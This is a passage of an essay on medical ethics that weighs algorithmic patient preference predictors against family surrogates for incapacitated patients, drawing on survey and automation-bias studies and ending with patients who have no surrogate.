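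A hospital could in principle separate these jobs, letting the algorithm choose the treatment while the son asks questions and complains. But he would have less leverage, since doctors would no longer need his agreement, which is part of why they take the time to explain things to him.

### The family's own claim

Buchanan and Brock also argued that relatives have a claim to decide that does not depend on what they know about the patient. They reasoned that everyone has a strong interest in close relationships, so outsiders should be reluctant to override a family's decisions.

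Hubbard and Greenblum reply that the gain in respect for the patient's autonomy would substantially outweigh any loss to the family. They add that if protecting relationships justified rejecting the algorithm, it would also justify overriding patients who can still decide for themselves, which is absurd.

The second reply fails because a consideration can outweigh an estimate of what the patient would choose without outweighing a decision the patient made herself. Also, if relatives are right about 68 patients in 100 and an algorithm about 72, replacing the relatives produces four more correct decisions but takes the decision away from 100 families. Treating four more people as they wished could still justify that, but the claim that the families' loss is "substantially outweighed" needs an argument.

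They also point to powers that families have already lost. The state now requires children to learn basic mathematics, and most people think the person who would give birth should have the main say about having a child. Few feel that the family has suffered much as a result. But these changes either gave power to the person whose life was at stake or protected a child's future freedom. The comparison with handing Mrs K's treatment to an algorithm depends on whether a prediction can stand in for her own choice, and people who reject the displacement argument usually deny that it can.

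Lamanna and Byrne themselves thought it would be dehumanising to automate these decisions routinely, because they saw making them as humanising. Hubbard and Greenblum answer that a son replaced by an algorithm would lose a role but keep his capacity to deliberate, just as a cousin does when the hospital consults the son instead of her. This refutes the idea that anyone becomes less of a person. It does less to answer Moore and colleagues, who wonder whether agonising together over what the patient would want has moral significance even when nobody can answer accurately. A family could still discuss the question after an algorithm had settled the treatment, but the discussion would be rather hollow.

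The son also has to live with the outcome. On its own, this seems a better reason to hear him than to let him decide, since many people live with the consequences of decisions that are not theirs to make. It is a stronger reason if his mother would have wanted the effect on him to count. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports three goals that patients endorse for such decisions: to get the treatments they want, to spare their families, and to keep their families involved. It cites a survey by Rid, Wesley and colleagues (2014), *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making during periods of incapacity*, as evidence that when these goals conflict, most patients put accurate prediction ahead of sparing their families stress. That favours Hubbard and Greenblum, at least on the question of stress.

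### Patients who would let relatives override them

The most awkward evidence for the displacement argument comes from patients who said they did not want their stated wishes to be decisive. *Patients who want their family and physician to make resuscitation decisions* (Puchalski, Zhong and colleagues, 2000) used data from two American projects, SUPPORT, which enrolled seriously ill adults in hospital, and HELP, which enrolled older inpatients. Patients stated a preference about resuscitation and said whether, if they lost capacity, they would want that preference followed or would want their family and doctor to decide.

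In SUPPORT, 504 of 646 patients (78.0%) chose to leave the decision to their family and doctor, as did 363 of 513 (70.8%) in HELP. People who did not want resuscitation were more likely to choose this, as were people who had a surrogate. A later analysis of SUPPORT data, *Deferred decision making* (2005), found that 277 of 362 seriously ill patients in pain (77%) would do the same.

These patients chose an option that combined family and doctor, not relatives alone. Some may have assumed that their family would respect their wishes anyway, rather than overrule them. The figures are also more than 20 years old, and no one offered the patients an algorithm.

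Preferences were less one-sided in a survey that distinguished family from doctors, *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions*, by Wendler, Wesley and colleagues. The 1,169 respondents were patients at a specialist hospital. Among those who had named a surrogate, 78.2% wanted that person to decide and 21.8% preferred their doctors. Among those who had named nobody, 66.1% wanted their family to decide and 33.9% preferred their doctors. Patients who wanted relatives to decide most often did so because they believed their loved ones knew what they would want.

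That reason fits the first premise of the displacement argument, and the belief is often mistaken. Hubbard and Greenblum could say that these patients want accuracy and are wrong about where to find it. But this doesn't easily explain the SUPPORT and HELP answers. A patient who has just told an interviewer that she does not want resuscitation doesn't need a relative to guess it. If she still wants her family and doctor to decide, she must want something else from them. Perhaps she doubts that a wish stated today will suit circumstances she cannot foresee, or she may want to leave her family some discretion.

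These findings are a problem for the displacement argument because Hubbard and Greenblum accept that the algorithm should withdraw if the patient would prefer it not to make recommendations. The algorithm would therefore have to predict who she would want to decide before predicting which treatment she would want. If three-quarters of patients would rather leave the decision to their family and doctor, an accurate algorithm would usually withdraw. The conclusion that algorithms should replace relatives by default then requires evidence that patients would prefer an algorithm to their families, which none of these surveys provides.

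### What surrogates want

Surrogates are more possessive of the decision than patients are. The 26 experienced surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* mostly welcomed a predictor, but thought they, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine its use. One called it a "roadmap", and others thought it would remind relatives that their task is to follow the patient's wishes. One enthusiast worried that making it compulsory would "computerize the decision".

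Some surrogates went further and said they chose what was best for the patient rather than what the patient would have chosen, which is wrong under substituted judgment. Others would recommend a predictor to people who had never discussed treatment with the patient, but saw no need to use one themselves because they thought they already knew what the patient wanted. Some of them were probably wrong, since confident relatives are often mistaken.

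The interviewers recruited the 26 volunteers through clinicians at four urban hospitals, so these views may not be typical. Still, they show a disagreement that better technology would not remove. Most patients in earlier studies wanted treatment that followed their own preferences, so they would presumably want a more accurate predictor used even if their relatives disliked it.

### Traditions and patients that the standard does not fit

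The displacement argument assumes that the aim is to reproduce one person's choice, but in many families patients don't make medical decisions alone even when they are well. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a 2026 review, cites studies in which most older Korean and Japanese adults preferred to delegate medical decisions to their families, while Western patients tended to prefer deciding alone or sharing the decision. If a father has always left such decisions to his eldest daughter, her authority comes from her place in the family rather than her ability to predict his choices, so an algorithm that predicted them perfectly would not have that authority.

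Earp and colleagues reply that even cultures that put less emphasis on individual autonomy widely accept that the patient's own values deserve some weight. They also welcome a proposal by Li and colleagues to adapt language models to Chinese medicine and culture. An adapted model might well predict that the father would want his daughter to decide. Predictions could also matter to a patient who privately disagrees with the family's way of doing things, because relatives are especially unlikely to report the disagreement and national averages cannot show which patients disagree.

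Brudney's criticism goes deeper because it applies to individualist patients too. In 2009 he gave Hubbard and Greenblum a quotation for their first premise. In "Substituted Judgment and The Paradigm Case Mistake", an article that Moore and colleagues discuss in their 2025 editorial, he questions how much the answer to "what would she choose?" should count. He argues that its weight depends on four things:

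- how well her values have held together over time;
- how well they fit with one another now;
- how far she has reflected on them and endorsed them;
- how committed she was to them.

Brudney contrasts two Jehovah's Witnesses who would both refuse a blood transfusion. One has been devout for decades. The other converted recently, is not especially devout and has belonged to several faiths. A predictor could be equally certain about both, and a traditional surrogate would refuse the transfusion for both. Brudney thinks the prediction nearly settles the matter for the first man but may matter little for the second.

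If he is right, an algorithm that outputs only the probability of refusal leaves out something essential, because a 95% probability should not have the same effect for the convert as for the lifelong believer. Developers could try to predict commitment as well. But the convert's predicted choice would still not settle what to do, so someone would have to make a judgment that is not itself a prediction.

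Brudney's view also offers only a limited defense of relatives as surrogates, because it shows that surrogates must do more than predict without showing that relatives are good at the other tasks. A doctor or an ethics committee might judge the convert's interests more fairly than his devout wife would.

### When surrogates follow their own values

Relatives might also use their freedom to interpret the patient's wishes as an excuse to do what they would want for themselves. In an earlier survey experiment, *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues found that people tended to choose treatments that matched their own preferences when the patient's wishes were unclear.

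Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a larger study, which Nicholas and others published in JAMA Network Open on 7 October 2026. Participants read two stories, each about an 85-year-old who was unconscious in hospital after a sudden, severe illness. One patient had dementia and the other did not. The researchers randomly varied other details, including the treatment, the surrogate's relationship to the patient and whether there was an advance directive. Participants then recommended what the surrogate should choose. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it.

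The effect of a directive is more striking. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) gives the share of cases in which participants recommended life-sustaining treatment:

| What the patient had requested in a directive | Patient with dementia | Patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| No directive | 15.6% | 38.9% |
| Life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% |
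| Comfort care only | 7.6% | 14.4% |

When patients with dementia had asked in writing for life-sustaining treatment, participants went against the request 59% of the time, compared with less than 8% when such patients had asked only for comfort care. Even for patients without dementia, participants disregarded a third of the written requests for treatment.

This is the best evidence for the claim that relatives cannot be trusted to act on what they know. These participants did not need a prediction, because they already had the patient's wishes. A more accurate algorithm as an adviser would probably have changed little.

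But the participants were advising fictional families, and only 2,004 of the 5,965 were caregivers of an adult. The percentages also don't show why participants answered as they did. The stories did not state the chance of survival or the severity of the dementia, so some participants may have reasonably concluded that a request made in better health no longer fitted the situation. Others, as the researchers suggest, may have wrongly believed that nobody with dementia can have a good life.

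They also do not show that an algorithm should decide. If a surrogate ignores a written request, the hospital can insist on the request without using software. A predictor is more useful where the patient's wishes are unclear and relatives substitute their own. The researchers suggest the simpler remedy of choosing a surrogate who shares one's values. A son who projects his own wishes onto his mother does little harm if she wants the same things. This helps only people who choose a surrogate, and many leave the choice to the law.

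### Whether a prediction would ease the burden

Proponents also argue that relatives would be better off with less responsibility for the decision. Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, examined how making these decisions affects surrogates. HealthDay reported that the review covered 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates and found that the emotional effects often lasted for months and sometimes years. According to *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate*, at least a third of surrogates suffered, most commonly from stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had chosen correctly. Nine of the studies also reported benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped the patient. Surrogates could lose that satisfaction if they no longer made the decision.

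Knowing which treatment the patient would have wanted was the factor that most often eased surrogates' burden. Proponents therefore conclude that a predictor would help, as Walter Sinnott-Armstrong suggested to Kusterbeck. Earp and colleagues add the case of an adult child who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent and suddenly has to take charge. A prediction might help the child accept the new role.

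A daughter who remembers her father refusing dialysis knows what he wanted. If she had only an algorithm's estimate of a 72% chance that he would refuse it, she would know there was a good chance of being wrong. The estimate might still make her feel better than having no evidence at all, but it is uncertain how much of the relief of knowing his wishes it would give her.

A prediction could also make things worse for the surrogate by contradicting her. A predictor that was right 70% of the time could contradict about 43 families in every 100, including some who had been sure of their decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes this as an ethical dilemma, because confidence protects surrogates from distress even when it is misplaced. The predictor might therefore help the patient but distress a surrogate who had been at peace with the decision. Earp and colleagues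 also concede that such conflicts could be stressful, and they call for careful testing.

No study appears to have tested whether a prediction that contradicts the family relieves their distress or adds to it. Trials of other kinds of support for families give some reason for caution. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites one in which palliative care specialists met relatives of chronically critically ill patients to give them information and emotional support. The meetings did not reduce the relatives' anxiety or depression, and may have increased their symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In another trial, a support programme improved relatives' opinion of how clinicians communicated but did not reduce their emotional burden.

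Alexia Torke, a researcher on surrogate decisions, told HealthDay (2018) that "information without emotional support may be harmful to surrogates", though her study could not prove cause and effect. Daniel Sulmasy, a doctor and ethicist, told American Medical News (2011) that deciding for someone else is "not a simple cognitive exercise". A predictor supplies only information, so a hospital that used one to spend less time talking with families could easily do harm.

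A useful trial would randomly give some surrogates a prediction and measure everyone's distress several months later. The researchers would need to run the predictor for every patient, including those whose relatives never saw the result, so that they could compare families whom the predictor contradicted with similar families who never learned of the disagreement. An average across all families could show no effect even if 57 in 100 felt better and 43 felt worse.

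### Whether families would talk less

People who expect an algorithm to stand in for a human surrogate may see less reason to discuss illness and death with their relatives. In a comment that Earp and colleagues quote, Gutiérrez-Lafrentz and colleagues call advance conversations "an irreplaceable human process". They want a predictor to encourage these conversations, not replace them.

Most studies find that these conversations barely improve relatives' predictions, but losing them could still matter because they serve other purposes. Mrs K can tell her son that she trusts him to decide, or that he should not feel guilty if he gets it wrong, and he can tell her that he could not bear to stop a ventilator. An algorithm could later predict that she would probably have forgiven him, but that is not the same as hearing it from her.

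Fewer conversations would also make a personalised predictor less accurate. The most informative item in a patient's records may be a long message to a friend about what she dreads. If she stops writing such messages because she expects the algorithm to take care of everything, it will rely more on indirect evidence.

Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor could prompt discussion, since a surrogate who disagrees with it has to explain why. That discussion could be valuable, but it does not replace a conversation with the patient, who by then has lost capacity and cannot take part.

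Their other suggestion, that a predictor draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, answers the worry better. Many people find it easier to correct a draft than to start with a blank page. If the draft says that Mrs K would refuse a ventilator after a severe stroke, she might show it to her son and explain why it is wrong. He would learn more from her reasons than from the corrected document. But she might also sign it without telling him, and he would first see it in intensive care. It is unknown which happens more often, but it probably depends on whether the designers make talking to a relative part of the process.

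### Deciding in advance who prevails

Since people disagree about who should decide, each person could choose while she still has capacity. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* proposes that advance directives record preferences about how decisions are made, including whether to use a predictor, as well as preferences about treatment. Hubbard and Greenblum's opt-out would also give people a choice, and the algorithm would decide for everyone who did not object or appoint a surrogate.

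The default matters because most people never complete a directive. Suppose 70% of people would want their relatives to prevail over an algorithm, 30% would want the reverse, and a third of each group record their choice. If relatives prevail by default, 20% of all patients end up with a decision-maker they did not want. If the algorithm prevails by default, 47% do. The real percentages are unknown because nobody has asked, but for now the existing surveys support leaving relatives in charge.

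A choice between a relative and an algorithm would miss some of what people care about. Mrs K might let the algorithm overrule her son when it favours continuing treatment, but let only him decide to stop treatment. She might want its estimate to count unless he knows of something that happened after she last updated her records. She might also ask the doctors not to show him the estimate, because she would rather risk the wrong treatment than have him spend years wondering whether he should have listened to a computer. That last request is understandable, but it would be hard to justify if substituted judgment were only about getting the treatment right.

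Under a law like Delaware's, the son would have to carry out her instruction to follow the algorithm, possibly against his own judgment. He should therefore know about it beforehand and have a chance to refuse the role. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* recommends that patients and surrogates discuss how they would want a predictor used, and that a patient who cannot agree with her surrogate consider appointing someone else.

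## How advice from an algorithm can become the decision

Proponents answer nearly every objection so far by saying that the algorithm will only advise and a human will decide. If so, the son keeps his role, someone remains accountable, and anyone who notices a mistake can ignore the output.

The reply assumes that people who are free to reject a prediction will do so when they have good reason to. A hospital's policy can't guarantee that. If relatives accept nearly every prediction, whatever they thought before they saw it, the algorithm is in effect making the decisions, even if the policy describes its predictions as advice.

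### How a prediction gains authority

Relatives facing a painful question may find a number hard to resist. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues point out that a personalised predictor attracts doctors as well as families because it seems to offer a direct, quantitative "answer" to a morally and emotionally complex choice. The prediction that Ms P would want dialysis, contrary to her family's view, may rest on three-year-old Facebook posts in which she tried to appear happy to her friends. Her children may have watched her quality of life decline since then, so their impressions could be better evidence than the posts, even though a percentage looks more precise.

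Rahimzadeh fears that surrogates would feel a greater "burden of proof" when an algorithm's prediction contradicts them. Earp and colleagues reply that families and clinicians who disagree already have to give reasons.

That is true, but a predictor makes the burden less even. In *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argues that a doctor who departs from an AI recommendation may have to justify that decision in a way that a doctor who follows it does not. The same could happen to relatives. Mrs K's doctor might ordinarily ask her son why he thinks his mother would want to stay on the ventilator. If there is a predictor, the doctor might instead ask why he thinks he knows better than a tool that is right 70% of the time. He would find that question much harder to answer, because his view may come from decades of small impressions that he can't put into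 words.

Lack of time could have the same effect even if nobody presses the son. Moin told Belanger that when a doctor with 24 patients to see meets a relative who resists sitting down to talk, everyone involved might default to the model as a shortcut. She also worries that changes in hospital culture would encourage staff and families to rely more on such products. Once a hospital has paid for a predictor, trained people to use it and put its output in the patient's chart, a doctor who ignores it may look careless.

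For *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 200 anaesthetists and 200 internists in Germany. They described a program that predicts patients' preferences from medical records and asked the doctors to write down its opportunities and risks. Three doctors saw no risks, 146 named the dehumanisation of decisions, and 55 named over-reliance, especially by inexperienced colleagues. One feared that people would assume the program was responsible and stop thinking for themselves.

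The doctors were answering an open question, so more than 55 might have agreed if asked directly about over-reliance. The benefit they mentioned most often was speed, with 122 mentions. That hope is hard to separate from Moin's worry, because doctors could save some of that time by talking less to families.

### What experiments with clinicians have found

Researchers have studied automation bias for decades, first in aviation and later in medicine. The experiments below concern diagnosis or similar tasks, and none involved surrogates or predictions of what a patient would want.

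The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides the clearest figures. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a category they believed an AI system had suggested for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
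|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The study did not use a real AI system, and its suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, which would be poor for a product that reads mammograms. That error rate is realistic for a preference predictor, though, since the best Swiss model was wrong about 29% of the time.

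More recent studies have found smaller effects. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed autism correctly 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested the wrong one. This gap overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because part of it comes from the help clinicians got from correct ones. Clinicians were somewhat more confident with the system than without it, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.058$). Their confidence did not depend on whether the system was right.

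*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, that measured trust separately from behaviour. Participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. If surrogates behave similarly, a son could doubt a prediction and still follow it.

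People do not always defer to AI, however. The same paper contrasts its result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly trusted their own judgment over AI advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten, though the others did not necessarily test for them. It also found that some clinicians dismissed alerts, and that some trusted the system far less after seeing it make a mistake.

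Surrogates might therefore defer more or less than clinicians do, but several findings suggest they defer more. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, and a prediction about an incapacitated patient is about as hard to verify as an output can be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and contradicting a prediction about one's own mother takes a lot of effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that less confident people seek more advice. It also reports that the evidence on time pressure is mixed, so Moin's worry about the overworked doctor is plausible but not established.

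But a daughter who has known her father for 40 years may be as sure of herself as the dermatologists were, and as some surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* were. The relatives most likely to defer are probably those who are unsure. Deferring does little harm if they have no idea what the patient wanted, but more if they have a good sense of the patient's wishes and little confidence in it.

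### What deference costs

Suppose relatives and an algorithm are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 families, both will be right in 49 cases and both wrong in 9. They therefore agree in 58 cases and are right in about 84% of those. They disagree in the other 42, and each is right in 21 of them.

Now suppose that relatives who disagree with the algorithm sometimes give way. If they do so in a share $d$ of disagreements, whichever side is right, the chance that an agreed answer is correct is

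$$\frac{0.49 + 0.21d}{0.58 + 0.42d}.$$

| Disagreements in which the relative gives way | Cases in which they appear to agree | Agreed answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 84% |
| Half | 79% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 70% |

If relatives always give way, the doctor hears the same answer twice, and the relative's agreement tells her nothing about whether it is correct.

The relatives' own accuracy remains 70% in every row, because the algorithm is wrong as often as they are when the two disagree. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would see no harm. But when relatives defer completely, the doctor no longer learns which families would have disagreed with the algorithm. In 42 of the 100 families, an open disagreement would have given her a reason to phone the patient's sister or look for old letters. If those enquiries led to the right answer in 30 of the 42 cases instead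 of 21, the total number of right answers would rise from 70 to 79.

False agreement could also change Mrs K's treatment. Suppose her hospital uses the 80% threshold for stopping a ventilator, half of such patients would refuse it, and the son and the algorithm are equally likely to be wrong in either direction. If each separately concludes that she would refuse, the chance that she would is 84%, and the hospital stops the ventilator. If the son only repeats the prediction, the chance is 70% and the ventilator should stay on, but the chart would read "son agrees" in both cases.

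Nobody knows how often surrogates would defer to an algorithm. People who tried an AI proxy sided with it in about half of their disagreements, the same rate as in the middle row of the table. They were judging their own wishes, and a relative guessing at someone else's might defer more easily. In practice, surrogates and algorithms also make some of the same errors, so even when they agree independently, they would be right less than 84% of the time.

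Routinely deferring to the algorithm would also go against what some patients want. According to Benzinger and colleagues, patients in an earlier survey supported using a predictor but preferred their surrogate's prediction when it differed from the algorithm's.

### Whether human involvement cancels the benefit

If hospitals did ensure that humans made the decisions, the predictor might no longer be much use. Riddle makes this argument in *Social Coercion, Patient Preferences, and AI-Substituted Judgments* (2024). As Earp and colleagues summarise it, it runs roughly as follows:

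1. A predictor is valuable because it avoids mistakes that people make under stress, such as panicking and reasoning badly.
2. It can avoid those mistakes only if clinicians have no effective part in the decision.
3. Clinicians have abilities that a predictor lacks, so excluding them does harm.
4. Hospitals therefore have to give up the benefit or accept the harm.

Earp and colleagues call this a false dichotomy and reject the second step. They say that keeping humans involved may lose some of the benefits of full automation, but that a predictor that only assists could still add enough to be worthwhile. They admit that finding the right balance will be a significant challenge.

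A middle course is possible, in which people use a predictor but can overrule it. Suppose the predictor is right about 70 of 100 patients, and people overrule it 20 times. If 12 of those changes correct a mistake and 8 introduce one, the number of correct decisions rises to 74. If the proportions are reversed, it falls to 66. Human involvement helps only if people overrule the predictor mainly when it is wrong.

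Trials of AI advice for doctors suggest that this is harder than it sounds. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, on managing patients' care, had a similar result.

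These results give some support to Riddle's second step. But in a diagnostic exercise, the doctor may have little information that the AI lacks. Mrs K's son knows about conversations that aren't recorded in her emails, so he has a better chance of recognising when the predictor is wrong. He can use this knowledge only if he feels able to contradict the predictor.

### Safeguards against deference

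Earp and colleagues would let families decide whether to consider a prediction at all. An anonymous reviewer of their 2026 paper, whose objection they printed in a footnote, doubted that this would be enough. The reviewer thought that surrogates might feel obliged to use even a fully voluntary predictor, and that staff distressed by apparent departures from a patient's wishes would add to the pressure. The reviewer had no argument that the problem was insurmountable, but called the P4 "sort of a Pandora's box" whose influence could spread widely and be hard to measure.

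The reviewer's point about staff is important because the estimate can influence Mrs K's son even if he declines to look at it. If her doctor has seen the 72%, it may affect how the doctor describes the prognosis or how often she suggests stopping treatment. A nurse who has seen it may find it upsetting to keep treating a patient who would probably refuse. Voluntary use protects the son only if he makes his choice before anyone runs the predictor, and even then staff may wonder why he didn't want to know.

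Earp and colleagues say that families who use the predictor should receive counselling on how it works and on treating its output as one source of evidence among others. This might help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which participants classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and warnings reduced the influence of its bias on their decisions. A useful warning would be specific, such as "this tool is wrong about three patients in ten, and we can't tell which three". But relatives of patients in intensive care are frightened and exhausted, so they may take in less than people in an experiment.

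Hospitals could also ask for the surrogate's view before showing them the algorithm's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security that reviews earlier research on automation bias, reports that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Tretter and Samhammer, critics whom Earp and colleagues cite, would not give relatives access to such systems. That would keep the son's view independent, but doctors would have a number that he could not see or dispute.

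It seems better to ask him first, write down his answer, and then show him the prediction, which would take only a few minutes. He could still give way, as people who tried the AI proxy did after stating their own choices. But the doctor would know that he first disagreed, a warning that would otherwise be lost if he deferred.

A fourth proposal is to show relatives evidence instead of a verdict, as Marchegiani's retriever would. Doctors would probably welcome this, since more than 70% of those surveyed by Benzinger and colleagues fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace an algorithm's steps. But explanations can make people more deferential. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that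 explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses presented, although the explanations contained errors.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. Mrs K's son can easily check that an email is real and when she wrote it, but he will find it much harder to judge whether it applies to her present situation. A moving sentence in her own words might also influence him more than any percentage. He should therefore see passages that support each side of the decision, with no overall score.

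An algorithm's advice may also carry more weight if it is spoken in the patient's voice. Ahmad expects that future models may do this, and he warned, in a paper Belanger quotes, that it could blur "the boundary between assistance and emotional manipulation". A son who hears his mother's voice ask him to stop the ventilator would find it very hard to treat the request as one piece of evidence among several. Developers can easily avoid this by not giving a predictor the patient's voice.

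Developers could also have the predictor give no estimate when it is unsure, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an experiment with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss something that is there. Families might similarly misread a missing estimate, for instance as a sign that the patient had no strong wishes.

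Earp and colleagues suggest small trials that would measure, among other things, whether people feel pressure to defer. The trials should also measure what surrogates do, because the nurses in the pilot study accepted half of the recommendations they should have rejected, even though they trusted those recommendations less.

Researchers could begin with 400 couples in which one partner, who still has capacity, states a treatment preference. The other partner would guess it, see an algorithm's prediction and have a chance to revise the guess. If partners and algorithm are each right 70% of the time and err independently, 84 partners will guess correctly and then see a wrong prediction, and 84 will guess wrongly and then see a correct one. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, a standard measure of automation bias is how often a wrong output overturns a correct judgment. If 20 partners in the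 first group switch and 60 in the second, there will be 40 more correct guesses overall, and accuracy will rise from 70% to 80%. If 40 switch in each group, accuracy will stay at 70%, but the partners' guesses will be less independent of the algorithm.

A trial like this could show which safeguards work before any patient's treatment depends on them, but not how staff and families would behave after ten years of routine use, when younger doctors had never worked without a predictor. To find that out, hospitals would have to keep recording surrogates' first answers long after the trial ended and check whether surrogates were deferring to the predictor more often.

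## Patients who have no surrogate

Asking for a relative's view before showing her a prediction works only if there is a relative to ask. Unrepresented patients are incapacitated, left no advance directive that settles the matter, and have no relative, friend or appointed agent available to decide for them. A hospital that used a preference predictor for these patients would displace no surrogate, but nobody who knew the patient could tell the hospital if the prediction was wrong.

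### Who they are and how common they are

In I.M. Matters' *Improving care for unrepresented older adults* (2025), Timothy Farrell, who chairs the ethics committee of the American Geriatrics Society, explains that many people have no directive and nobody to turn to, so they become unrepresented as soon as they lose capacity. The article puts the number of unrepresented older Americans between 70,000 and 330,000, a wide range that shows how hard they are to count.

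The main hospital figures are about 20 years old. Pierson (2007), in *Making Decisions about ICU Care When There is No Next of Kin*, describes a study in which 16% of patients admitted to the medical intensive care unit of a West Coast hospital lacked capacity and had no surrogate. In a larger study, *Life Support for Patients without a Surrogate Decision Maker* by White, Curtis and colleagues, the same was true of about 5% of patients who died in intensive care at seven medical centres in 2004 and 2005. The 16% is a share of admissions at one hospital and the 5% is a share of deaths at seven, so the difference doesn't show a decline.

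In a later survey, nearly half of hospital clinicians saw at least one unrepresented patient a month, according to *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Patients in the ICU*, a 2020 policy statement by Pope, Bennett and colleagues for two American medical societies. *Current situation of the hospitalization of persons without family in Japan* reports that about 70% of hospitals there admit someone without family each year, though not all of these patients lack capacity.

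Some unrepresented patients have outlived their families, and others have cut ties with relatives who abused them. Many are homeless, mentally ill or addicted to drugs or alcohol.

In *Making Medical Treatment Decisions for Unrepresented Older Adults*, Pope (2025) tells doctors that a patient who seems unrepresented usually is not. The 2020 statement recommends a thorough search before anyone else decides for the patient. Staff can go through the patient's belongings, check social media, call the neighbours and hire a private investigator. They should also test the patient's capacity carefully. A confused woman who cannot weigh the risks of surgery may still be able to say whom she trusts to decide for her.

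### Who decides for them now

In the United States, who decides for a patient without a surrogate depends on the state. Pope and colleagues listed these arrangements in 2020. Some of the weaknesses in the last column come from their statement, and others are inferences.

| Who decides | States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The treating physician alone | Connecticut, Nebraska, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oregon | She need not explain her reasons to anyone |
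| The treating physician and a second physician | Arizona, Arkansas, Louisiana, Tennessee, Texas | The second may be a colleague who prefers not to disagree |
| A team, or a physician or proxy with an ethics committee | Alabama, California, Colorado, Montana | It takes longer, and members may agree too easily |
| An outsider, such as a clinical social worker or a member of the clergy | Florida, Texas | He may know little about the patient or the treatment |
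| A court | New York | Treatment may have to wait |

Professional bodies disagree too. In 2016 the American Medical Association favoured the hospital's ethics committee, while in 2019 the American College of Physicians favoured a guardian appointed by a court. In South Korea, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) interviewed 37 hospital staff for *Decision Making about Life-Sustaining Treatment for Unrepresented Adults in Korean Hospitals*. Some said their hospitals had no guidelines, and others didn't know whether there were any.

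In the West Coast hospital, physicians mostly made these decisions on their own. Pope and colleagues object that doctors vary widely in what they consider appropriate and that, in several studies, they decided according to their own preferences. The hospital's finances, a shortage of beds, or a wish to avoid conflict with colleagues can also influence them. Most states bar hospital employees from serving as a patient's appointed agent because of such conflicts of interest, so it is odd that some let the treating physician decide alone.

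According to Pope and colleagues, most unrepresented patients are overtreated. A nurse quoted in *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians' Decisions to Withhold or Withdraw* describes the usual practice as doing everything to keep the patient alive until staff can find someone. But some doctors stop treatment because no one is there to object, and others delay it until an emergency lets them act without consent. Unrepresented patients often stay in intensive care twice as long as other patients. Their hospital stays are long partly because nobody can authorise a discharge.

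### Why a predictor may be most justified here

The usual objection that an algorithm would take over a relative's role does not apply to these patients. A predictor has to be more accurate than the doctor or committee who would otherwise decide, not more accurate than relatives, who predict patients' wishes correctly about 68% of the time. The doctor or committee may never have heard the patient speak, and nobody knows how often they are right.

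Earp and colleagues find it hard to imagine a better way to approximate what these patients wanted than a personalised predictor or something like it. They argue that it would provide some information about the patient's preferences where there would otherwise be none. They accept that using it for such vulnerable people raises concerns about fair procedure, but would address these with safeguards rather than exclude the patients. A spokesperson for UW Medicine, where Ahmad plans to test his models, mentioned patients with no next of kin when she explained to Belanger why the research matters.

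This argument assumes that a decision made without a predictor would use no evidence of the patient's wishes, which is often untrue. Pope and colleagues would have a committee look for evidence in old medical notes, past treatment choices and the memories of people who have cared for the patient. The director of a care home may have known a resident for decades. When such evidence exists, a predictor is useful only if it adds something to it, and the patient may be worse off if the hospital runs a predictor instead of looking for evidence. Pope and colleagues also think that a serious effort to learn who the patient is shows respect for him, even if it turns up little.

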